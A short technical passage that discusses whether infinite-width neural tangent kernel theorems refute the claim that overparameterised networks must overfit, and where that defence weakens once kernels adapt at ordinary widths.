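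An unrealistic case can also refute a general claim. According to *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019), theorems based on kernel methods give meaningful generalisation guarantees even at infinite width. The number of weights alone therefore cannot make a network overfit, although it once seemed natural that a network with far more weights than examples must do so.

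This defence is weaker when the extreme width changes how the network learns. A network that stays near its random start uses a fixed kernel. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that at ordinary widths the kernel can adapt to the target, which can greatly reduce the number of examples needed when the initial kernel suits the task poorly. A sharper constant in a near-initialisation theorem would not capture this reduction. The defence applies better to the three-layer theorem, because its mechanism, in which the second layer builds on what the first has learned, also seems to operate in small networks, judging by the experiments with 30 binary inputs.
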